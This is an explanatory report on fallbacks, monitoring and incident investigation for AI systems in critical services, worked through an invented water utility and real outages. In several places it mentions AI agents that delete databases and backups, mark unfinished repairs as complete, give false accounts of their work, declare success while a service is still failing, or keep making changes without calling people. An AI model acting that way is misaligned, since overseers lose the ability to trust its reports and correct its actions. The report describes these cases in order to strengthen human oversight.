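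If the service has to continue, conventional automation is usually the best first fallback, provided the operator has maintained it. People can handle situations that its rules do not cover, but they work far more slowly. When neither can do all the work, the operator has to reduce the service, and should decide beforehand which customers lose it first. Many services need these fallbacks in sequence, with staff taking over if the conventional controller also fails.

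### The timing test

A manual fallback, like human supervision, works only if people can act before harm occurs. Here, acting includes a handover and a recovery:

time to detect + time to hand over + time to recover by hand < time the service can run unattended

During the handover, the operator finds out what state the equipment is in and takes control. Recovery ends when the service is stable again.

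Suppose the invented utility's tank holds 1,200 cubic metres of usable water. The town uses 200 cubic metres an hour at night and 800 at seven in the morning. In the worst case, the AI and the old controller both fail and all the pumps stop. An alarm alerts the three operators within 10 minutes, and they need 15 minutes to check the network and lock out the AI. One of them then drives to the main pumping station and starts the pumps on site, which takes 35 minutes, while the other two stay to watch the pressure and answer calls. The pumps are therefore running again within 60 minutes of the failure.

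| Situation | Water left (cubic metres) | Time unattended | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night, full tank | 1,200 | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| 7 am, full tank | 1,200 | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 7 am, half-full tank | 600 | 45 minutes | −15 minutes |
| 7 am, nearly empty tank | 200 | 15 minutes | −45 minutes |

The utility therefore needs at least 800 cubic metres in the tank at seven, and ordinary software should prevent the AI from planning for less. If traffic or a locked gate could make the takeover 50% longer, the tank has to be full.

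Staffing affects the result as much as storage does. An operator alone on shift could not leave the control room and would have to call in a colleague from home. If that added an hour, the takeover would last two hours, and the utility would fail the test at seven even with a full tank.

Staff also have to be able to keep working without the AI after the first hour. The AI issues about 50 pump commands an hour, partly to follow electricity prices. Operators could manage with a simpler schedule of ten an hour, but electricity would cost more. At three minutes per pump command, one minute per alarm and ten minutes per work order, a normal day's work would take about 40 of the operators' combined 72 hours, and a storm could easily use up the rest.

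### The air traffic failure of August 28, 2023

NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, had both an automatic backup and a manual fallback for its flight-planning system. Both proved inadequate on a busy public holiday. The software was conventional, but an AI system with a similar backup could fail in the same way. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an independent panel wrote for the regulator, gives this sequence:

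1. At 8:32 am, the system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and searched for the point where it would leave.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added them.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software accepted the match.
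4. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep the data from reaching controllers.
5. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software, and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The system had already handled more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of circumstances.

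Staff began entering flight data by hand, but seven terminals could handle only about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers still had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. NATS estimates that after about two hours there are too many changes to enter by hand. The service could therefore run for about two hours without restrictions, but the repair took almost six hours.

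| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:32 am | Both systems disconnect |
| 10:12 am | After failed attempts to help remotely, an on-call engineer agrees to come in |
| 11:00 am | NATS limits UK airspace to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 am | The engineer arrives |
| 12:32 pm | The stored data runs out |
| 12:39 pm | Engineers speak to the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 1:00 pm | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
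| 2:27 pm | Automatic processing resumes |
| 6:03 pm | The last restrictions end |

Restarting the system did not help, because another system kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue and resent it after every reconnection. The NATS engineers did not recognise the fault message and followed a procedure that brought in more specialised help one level at a time. No single manager was in charge of the incident. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted.

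If NATS had called the manufacturer after half an hour and the later steps had taken just as long, automatic processing might have resumed at about 10:50, before the restrictions began. This estimate is probably optimistic, because NATS engineers had already ruled out several causes, which sped up the manufacturer's work. Even so, setting a fixed time for calling outside experts is a simple precaution.

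The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000, another 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so the fallback kept aircraft safe even though it did not prevent the disruption.

NATS calculated that handling 80% of the normal volume by hand would take about 200 extra staff in the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this was not justified, but thought the system should have set the faulty plan aside and continued with the rest. NATS objected that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. The system could deal with this by setting aside a single faulty plan but stopping if several failed in a row.

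NATS later discovered that the 2018 version of the software would have passed the faulty plan to a person and kept running. NATS had not known that a 2021 rewrite removed the check responsible for this. Operators should therefore retest the fallback after every update, using inputs known to have caused problems.

### Common-cause failure and real independence

The two NATS systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same code, as AWS's three Enactors did. The same flight plan disabled both NATS systems.

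A simple model shows how much such causes matter. If p is the chance that one system fails during a given period, and β the share of its failures that also disable the backup, then

chance that both fail ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

Suppose two systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given week. If their failures are independent (β = 0), both fail in one week in a million. If 5% of failures have a common cause (β = 0.05), both fail in about one week in 20,000, or 50 times as often. A third identical copy would hardly help, because the common cause would make it fail too.

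Buying a second program does not guarantee that it will fail independently of the first, either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent. This is another reason to prefer a simpler fallback, like the safe controller in the Simplex design, to a second program written to do the same job.

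| Area | Possible common cause | What the utility needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The same bug or the same update | A controller that runs without the AI's code, and no updates to both in the same week |
| Data | A stuck gauge, or an input that crashes both systems | A separate level sensor, and a way to set bad inputs aside |
| Supplier | A bankruptcy, an expired licence or a service outage | A controller that works without the AI supplier's servers |
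| Network | A cut cable or a failed login service | Controls at the pumping station that work offline |
| Staff | One engineer who is needed for both jobs | Someone to run the pumps while the engineer repairs the AI |

Full independence in every row would be expensive. NATS told the panel that the main obstacle to using different software in the backup was the cost of developing, integrating and checking it. The company does use different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. The utility can similarly spend most on the protections that keep the tank from running dry.

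### Depending on one model provider

Many operators use a language model that runs on its developer's servers, so an outage of those servers can disable every function that relies on the model. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, which Walker described as unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026). *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (Monitor, 2026) reports that Claude's problems lasted just under three hours and that Google's Gemini was also affected.

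Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its outage on an infrastructure problem. OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour, although a second period of errors followed. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours.

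CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages coincided by chance or because of a hidden shared dependency, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. Either way, an operator that used one of these models as the backup for another could have lost both.

A provider can also fail partially. OpenAI traced an outage on June 9 and 10, 2025, to a routine operating system update that cut many of its servers off from the network. At the peak, about 25% of requests from customers' software failed, and the worst period lasted six hours. If an agent needs ten successful requests to finish a task and each has an independent 25% chance of failing, it will finish about 6% of tasks without a retry. Retrying helps, but it also adds to the load on a service already short of capacity.

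Error messages can be misleading during an outage. OpenAI (2026) reported that its coding agent, Codex, wrongly rejected requests with the code HTTP 429 during an incident of about two and a quarter hours on June 2, 2026. This code normally means the customer has sent too many requests. A program that relied on it might slow down and wait instead of switching to the fallback. It is safer to trigger the fallback when no valid answer arrives within a set time, whatever the error message.

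A second provider is useful if it doesn't share a data centre, cloud company or login service with the first. The operator has to ask about this, because it can't tell from a product's name where the model runs. The second model also has to pass the same tests as the first. It may slow down if thousands of other customers switch to it at the same time. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask suppliers whether their products can run on site or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. A smaller model on the utility's own computers would keep working through an internet outage, but it might do the job less well.

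Availability figures in a contract are only a rough guide, because a promise of 99.9% a year allows almost nine hours of outage, which could all come on one day. For the timing test, the operator needs to plan for the longest single interruption. If the old controller ran the pumps, a three-hour outage would cause the water utility little trouble, since only about a dozen work orders would have to wait. Patients could die if an ambulance dispatch centre went three hours without a fallback.

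### Whether manual skill decays

A manual fallback also depends on people who can still do the work. The most direct evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses past records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. After the introduction, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

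The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The design cannot establish that AI caused the decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as other possible explanations. Budzyń and colleagues also acknowledge the centres' increased workload as a possible source of error. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second (including those with AI), because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list.

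van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the interpretation as well. They argue that doctors who use a reliable tool may shift their attention to other parts of the task, which is unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed without it. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

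Two other studies found no lasting decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes three years of research by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre, in which detection without AI did not get worse. The research team included developers of the AI system.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

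| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Thirteen doctors are too few to rule out a moderate decline, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline in Poland may therefore disappear after doctors stop using AI.

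That possibility is only partly reassuring for a fallback. An operator who has to take over the pumps within an hour has no time to regain old habits, and so is closer to the Polish doctors on a day without AI. The skill of someone who only watches an AI schedule pumps may also decay faster than a colonoscopist's, because colonoscopists still handle the instrument when AI is on. None of these studies tested that, so the utility has to measure it among its own operators.

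### Drills with the AI switched off

A drill measures how long a takeover really takes and exposes problems that nobody would notice on paper. At NATS, for example, the system's design made it hard to verify the on-call engineer's password during the incident. The panel recommended regular rehearsals across the aviation sector because systems, circumstances and people change.

The utility could start with a tabletop discussion, then switch off the AI on a quiet afternoon when the tank is full. Later drills should be unannounced and include further problems, such as a dead phone line or a missing supervisor. Staff should time detection, handover and recovery separately and enter the results in the timing test. If recovery takes 50 minutes instead of the planned 35, the utility needs 1,000 cubic metres in the tank at seven, up from 800.

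Every operator has to take part in the drills. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes about 15 operators, so with one drill a month, each would practise only every five months. The utility would need 20 drills a year for everyone to practise once a quarter. A perfect record over 12 drills would still be limited evidence of reliability, since it is compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. Drills are more useful as a way to find faults while the tank is full.

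### A minimum of manual practice

Operators also need routine practice between drills. The utility might require each operator to schedule the pumps by hand for one shift a month. No study has established how much practice is enough, so this is only a starting point. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling work with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. If the tank starts to fall too low under manual schedules, operators need more practice.

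Staff should do some of their practice away from the screen. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training them to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings. An operator who can hear that a pump is running dry can act even if the control room display is wrong.

If the AI performs better than staff, results will be worse while they practice without it. The utility would pay more for electricity during manual shifts, and a hospital might miss diagnoses. Hospitals can do part of the training in simulation to reduce that risk.

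### When to switch off and back on

During an incident, managers may hope that the AI will recover in a few more minutes. Written criteria make it easier to act. The utility could require operators to switch to the old controller if:

- the AI sends no valid response for ten minutes;
- its account of a valve or pump contradicts the meters;
- the tank falls below the level that the timing test requires;
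- one of its commands would have emptied the tank if another protection had not stopped it.

Any operator should be able to switch the AI off without asking permission, because switching to a working fallback by mistake does little harm. Switching the AI back on requires more caution, so a second person should first confirm that engineers have found or isolated the cause of the failure, that the AI has current readings and valve positions, and that it handles the input that triggered the failure. At NATS, engineers successfully processed test flight plans an hour before automatic processing resumed.

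The utility can then run the AI for a few hours without letting it control the pumps, before returning them to its control one at a time. The level for switching the AI back on should be well above the level for switching it off. If the utility switches it off at 800 cubic metres and back on at 801, control could pass back and forth every few minutes.

### Restoring from backups the AI cannot reach

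A fallback also needs correct data. If an agent has overwritten the valve register, operators who take over by hand may close the wrong valve. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend defining a known good state that staff can restore from a backup. For the utility, this includes the pump controller's program and settings, the valve register, open work orders, and the AI's version and instructions.

The PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database. The utility's agent should therefore have no access to its backups, and at least one backup should be offline. A printed valve map is also worth keeping, since operators can read it when the network is down.

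The utility has to choose how often to make copies and how long to keep them. With a backup at 2 am, a deletion at 5 pm loses 15 hours of changes, or about 60 work orders. False entries can go unnoticed for much longer than deletions. If an agent has been marking unfinished repairs as complete for three weeks and the utility keeps backups for only two, every copy contains the error. Keeping one copy from each month for a year would solve this at little cost.

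Staff should regularly restore a backup of the valve register to a separate computer, check a sample of its entries against the real valves, and time the whole process. If restoring the register takes four hours, operators will need the printed map for at least that long.

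## Monitoring in operation and finding the cause of an incident

A backup of the valve register is useful only if somebody notices that the live register is wrong. Operators therefore have to keep checking an AI system after launch and store the records they would need to reconstruct an incident.

### What to record

For each decision, the invented water utility should keep:

- the readings and documents the AI received, with the time of each;
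- the version of the model, its instructions and its settings;
- the output, including any stated confidence;
- every tool call and the tool's reply;
- who approved the decision, what their screen showed and how long they took;
- any override, meaning that a person rejected or changed the AI's decision, and the reason for it;
- what the meters showed afterwards.

The software that carries the commands should write this log, and the agent should not be able to change it, because the agent's account may be false. Storing the log costs little, since 2,000 decisions a day at 50 kilobytes each take up about 36 gigabytes a year. The utility should keep the log for more than a year so that it can compare one January with the next. A benefits office has to weigh the value of keeping its log that long against privacy, because its records contain details of people's finances.

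With complete records, engineers can rerun a bad decision. They should rerun it many times, because a language model's output can vary even when the input is the same. If the AI names the wrong valve in 18 of 20 reruns, something in the input or instructions probably caused the error. If it does so only once, the error was probably random, and engineers may search the input for a cause that isn't there. Reruns also require the version of the model that made the decision, which the supplier may have retired unless the contract prevents it.

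### Drift, independent measures and near misses

Drift is a change over time that makes live work differ from the cases in the tests. One common measure is the population stability index, which lenders use to check credit models. Analysts sort the inputs into bands and calculate

index = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the share of test cases in a band and aᵢ the share of current cases. Suppose water demand was low in 50% of the hours in the test data, medium in 40% and high in 10%. In a July drought, the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%, which gives an index of 0.32. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift. A high value does not prove that the AI is making more errors, but it is a good reason to test it again on dry weather.

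The index does not detect changes in what a reading means, such as those caused by a new connecting pipe. To catch these, the utility can compare the AI's predictions with an independent measure, for example by checking its hour-ahead forecast of the tank level against a separate gauge. An average error that grows from 5 cm to 20 cm over a month is a warning, even if every input looks normal.

No gauge can confirm that a repair was done, so if the AI may close work orders, somebody has to visit a sample of the repairs. Suppose 2% of the closed orders are false and a crew inspects ten at random each week. The crew has an 18% chance of finding a false one in any given week and a 55% chance over four weeks, so a small sample can take a month or more to expose the problem.

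A near miss is an error that a protection stopped before it did harm, such as a speed command that the pump controller rejected. The utility should record which protection stopped each near miss. A wrong command that reached the float switch in the tank is more worrying than several that a reviewer refused, because the switch was the last protection.

### What a falling override rate can mean

Managers often welcome a fall in overrides as a sign that the AI has improved, but reviewers who have stopped paying attention also override less. With e, c and f as before (the AI's error rate, the share of errors caught and the share of sound decisions wrongly changed),

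override rate = ec + (1 − e)f

Suppose the utility's operators review 200 dangerous decisions a day, and the override rate falls from 5% in January to 2% in June. Two very different explanations fit:

| | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Sound decisions changed | Override rate | Errors let through each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5% | 80% | 1% | 5% | 2 |
| June, if the AI has improved | 1.3% | 80% | 1% | 2% | 0.5 |
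| June, if reviewers are inattentive | 5% | 30% | 0.5% | 2% | 7 |

Blind re-decisions can separate the two. The utility takes a random sample of past cases, including ones that reviewers approved, and asks a second operator to decide each one from the original readings, without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. Where the answers differ, the utility uses a third person's judgment or later meter readings to determine who was right. A difference alone doesn't show an error, because two good operators may choose different pump schedules that both work.

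With 300 cases, the utility would expect about four AI errors if the model has improved and about 15 if it has not. If it treats nine or more errors as a sign that the model has not improved, it will reach the wrong conclusion less than 4% of the time, whichever is true. Reviewing 300 cases at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which can be spread over a month at ten cases a day. The planted errors described earlier measure how attentive reviewers are, but measuring how often the AI is wrong requires real cases. Neither method can detect an error if a faulty gauge gave both the AI and the reviewers the same false reading.

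### A threshold for switching back

Monitoring should lead to action at a level that the operator has chosen in advance. For example, the utility could return the pumps to the old controller whenever the meters contradict six or more of the AI's 1,200 pump commands in one day. A contradiction here means that the flow or tank level ends up outside the range the AI predicted. If such errors are independent, the rule works as follows:

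| Share of commands contradicted | Expected number a day | Chance of switching back on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (normal) | 1.2 | 0.15% |
| 0.3% | 3.6 | 16% |
| 1% | 12 | 98% |

At the normal rate, the rule causes an unnecessary switch about once every two years. It nearly always detects a tenfold rise within a day, but takes about six days on average to detect a threefold rise. With a limit of four, it would detect rises sooner but cause an unnecessary switch about once a month. The utility might accept that, since the old controller only uses some extra electricity. Ordinary software should do the counting and switching, so that nobody has to argue for a switch during a busy shift.

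### The outages of November 2026

Investigators can establish AI's part in an incident only by following the chain of events. In November 2026, public discussion often skipped this step. Several large American systems failed within six days, and many people suspected AI:

| Date | What failed | Explanation so far | Evidence of a link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft email and Teams | A bug from July, more network traffic and reduced server capacity | None; Microsoft says AI agents were not involved |
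| November 13 | Air traffic control | A new router that flooded the network | None |
| November 16 | Payments and online banking at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | Second-hand accounts that blame hurried patches |
| November 17 | The National Security Agency's internal network | Patching of PHP, a programming language | Similar accounts, but it is not known who or what found the flaw |

On the evening of November 16, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that he believed AI was behind the failures, and he called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, reports that Mullin relied on a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, told Lichtenberg that he had the same intuition and doubted that anyone had fully investigated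 the incidents. Neither man offered evidence from the affected systems.

### The ground stop

SMART, the FAA's planning tool, was an obvious possible cause because it had gone into use nationwide three days earlier. It was also already controversial. According to ABC News, House Democrats complained in their October letter requesting an audit that frontline safety staff had little or no input into the tool's development.

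FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave the first detailed explanation to a House committee on December 1. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) and Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026) report this sequence:

1. On October 21, technicians tried to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed.
2. They returned on November 13. The main fibre-optic line had a fault that the technician did not know about, and the router had trouble configuring itself.
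3. The technician "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words.
4. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, which spread through the network.
5. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centers, at times on both primary and backup lines, and the FAA stopped flights.

Others describe the cause differently. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on December 2 that the contractor L3Harris, which owns and operates the network, had misconfigured the router and created a "loop of data". He also said its technicians on site were not properly equipped to monitor for problems. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer to modify the software.

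In all three accounts, the new router flooded the network. The accounts differ on who should have prevented it, and the people giving them have an interest in the answer. MPR News reports that a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. This is evidence against a purely local mistake, because a damaged line in Arkansas would not explain the problem in Texas.

ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls this finding the "preliminary root cause". After Duffy's testimony, his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy claimed that L3Harris had not provided network test logs after the failure, which the company disputes.

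SMART has no role in any of these accounts. It only gives advice and does not configure routers. The router was installed on the day of the failure, and engineers can explain how it disrupted the radar feeds, whereas the only evidence against SMART is timing. An investigator could still use traffic logs to determine whether SMART's data streams added to the load on the same network, though no official has suggested that they did.

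### Patches for flaws that AI had found

AI may have contributed indirectly to the bank and NSA outages. AI models now find security flaws very quickly, and organisations hurry to fix them before attackers use similar tools. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report by *The Washington Sun*, which cited three people familiar with private talks. They said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that such fixes temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report.

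The evidence is stronger for some steps of this explanation than for others. The growth in patching is well documented. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

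There is also good evidence that a patch caused the NSA outage. The agency mentioned only "routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching PHP, as did several sources who spoke to CBS News (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). It was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw being patched (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The network appeared to be working again by November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

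The case is weaker for the banks. Chase blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system". Lichtenberg, citing Fox Business, reports that an FBI official traced the trouble to a software release from earlier that day. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the banking outages. The release may therefore have been a security patch, but Chase has not confirmed this. Chase may also have been the only bank that failed. It said other banks had trouble only with transactions that involved Chase, and Bank of America said its own systems ran normally.

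Wells Fargo had a separate outage on December 2 and had not explained the cause by the next day, according to *'It is not cyber-related'* (Amure, 2026).

Warner cautiously suggested that fixing AI-found flaws could be straining networks, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). Tangermann (2026) had a much less cautious headline the same day, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*. The article itself describes system updates intended to defend against AI.

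### Four questions for an investigator

An AI system can give a false output during an incident without contributing to the incident. Suppose the utility's AI reports a pressure of 3.1 bar when the gauge shows 2.1, but the operator reads the gauge and never opens the AI's summary. The false report then has no effect on what the operator does. An investigator should therefore determine whether AI output contributed to the incident by looking for a person or machine that acted on it.

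An AI output may have made no difference to an incident even if somebody used it. If the valve register is wrong, for example, an operator working without the AI would close the same wrong valve. The investigator should ask **whether the event would have happened without the AI** and, if so, whether it would have happened as soon or done as much damage. An agent that repeats a clerk's mistake 500 times overnight makes the consequences much worse, even though the original error was the clerk's.

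Nearly every serious incident also involves a failed or missing barrier, so the investigator has to find out **which barrier should have stopped it**. Finally, asking **whether the same barrier would have stopped a person** helps to choose the remedy. If it would have stopped a person but the AI could bypass it, the AI has too much access. If it would have stopped neither, replacing the AI with a person would not remove the danger.

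| Question | Ground stop | NSA and Chase outages |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI output enter the chain? | No evidence that it did | Possibly, as a list of flaws to fix; unconfirmed for both |
| Would it have happened without AI? | Yes, on every official account | Perhaps later or less often, with fewer patches to install |
| Which barrier failed? | Nothing prevented a forced installation, and the network did not contain the flood | Probably testing before release; neither organisation has published details |
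| Would it have stopped a person? | A rule to halt after a failed configuration would have stopped this technician | Better testing would catch a bad patch whoever found the flaw |

Even if AI found the flaws, it may have been right about all of them, and the organisations may then have installed the fixes too quickly. An incident caused this way would be a consequence of using AI, but not of hallucination. A more accurate model would not prevent it, and might even find more flaws and add to the workload.

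### What "user error" leaves out

People who explain an incident often have to choose between blaming the user and blaming the AI. Amazon attributed the interruption involving Kiro to "user error". Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called the November patching problems a "failure of implementation". He told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

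The phrase "user error" tends to hide that detail. People who use it end the inquiry at the last person to act, without asking what that person could see, how much time they had or why one mistake was enough. The router case did not involve AI, but the wording raises the same difficulty. Bedford's statement that a technician "forced it through" is less damning given that the technician did not know about the damaged line. Duffy spoke of "our vendor's error", then conceded under questioning that his department's oversight had fallen short.

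Blaming an incident on the AI leaves out the decisions of the people who gave the system its permissions, set the deadline and decided how much testing was enough. It also suggests that the remedy is a better model, when a second approval might have been sufficient.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance rejects the idea that the patching problems were an implementation failure. He compares them to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He also expects the number of fixes to fall once organisations have worked through the underlying flaws.

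Leaving flaws unpatched is also risky, but an organisation can choose how it installs the patches. If each of 40 patches has an independent 1% chance of breaking something, the chance that at least one does is 33%, whether they are installed together or one by one. Installing them one by one, on a single server first, makes the bad patch easy to identify and limits the damage. It also takes longer, so the patches for the most dangerous flaws have to be installed first.

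Investigators can avoid the dispute by describing actions and barriers in the incident report. For the ground stop, they might write that a technician installed a router that had failed to configure itself, that no procedure prevented the installation, and that the network did not contain the resulting flood.

### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want AI agents to handle outages as well. Boris Tane, who founded a company on this idea, proposes that agents respond to every alert first, fix what they can, and call a person only for something new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, quotes the proposal and predicts that it will cause a new kind of incident.

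Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, accepts that agents will repair many faults. The argument is based on Ashby's law, a principle of control theory which states that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of situation. Agents are complex enough to handle a wide range of faults, but this complexity also makes their behaviour harder for people to predict. Hochstein expects models to become harder to predict as they improve.

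Eventually, a fault will be too difficult for the agents. Tane assumes they will then call a person, but Hochstein fears they will keep trying and make things worse. In that case, engineers would arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed since, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

Hochstein is making a forecast and cites no outage that followed this course, but parts of it have already happened. During the DynamoDB outage, automatic health checks kept removing working equipment until engineers switched them off. In the repair tests by Fu and colleagues, agents often declared success while the service was still failing. An agent that wrongly concluded it had fixed the fault would not call anyone, so Tane's arrangement would fail in the cases where people are most needed.

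The main argument for using agents is that they save time. At NATS, the on-call engineer arrived more than three hours after the failure. An agent could have started reading error messages within seconds, and most faults are less unusual than that one. Agents can also collect evidence without changing anything, as Amazon's assistant did when it searched the logs. An engineer who receives the relevant log entries with the alarm can start work sooner, provided they check the entries.

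The utility could get much of this benefit without waiting for the agent to give up. Its timing test leaves a margin of 30 minutes when the tank is full at seven in the morning. If an agent worked on the pumps for 40 minutes before the alarm reached an operator, the tank would run dry. The alarm should go to the agent and the operator at the same time, so the agent can try one or two reversible repairs while the operator prepares to take over. A single switch should stop all agents at once. If the billing system has a minor fault at 3 am, it is more reasonable to let the agent work alone until morning.

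### What incident databases can show

Public databases are of limited use for finding out how often AI causes incidents. For example, the entry on Kiro, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), links to five reports, including Amazon's rebuttal, and its description attributes the disputed claims to their sources. But an automatic classifier has labelled the main cause as "AI", so anyone who counts labels without reading the entries would record a disputed cause as settled.

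The date of the incident is approximate. Editors created the entry in April 2026, almost four months after the outage, so figures for recent months are likely to be incomplete. The database also groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first reported incident, so one entry can cover many events.

News coverage also affects the count. The OECD's monitor, which the entry links to, collects and classifies incidents automatically from news sources. It is therefore more likely to include an outage at a famous company than a wrong work order closed by a small utility's AI, which the utility may tell nobody about. Misleading headlines can also add incidents in which AI played little or no part, so the total is not reliable even as a minimum.

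The largest gap in incident data is the number of decisions that went well. If reported incidents double in a year while the use of AI triples, the number of reported incidents per use has fallen by a third. Without a count of uses, nobody can distinguish this from a real decline in safety. Legal reporting duties will fill only part of the gap, because they cover serious incidents, not ordinary use.

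Incident databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does. A utility can read how an agent came to delete a live system, check whether its own agent has similar permissions, and add the case to its tests. The utility's own log is a better source for how often failures happen, because it records every pump command, including the ones that caused no trouble.
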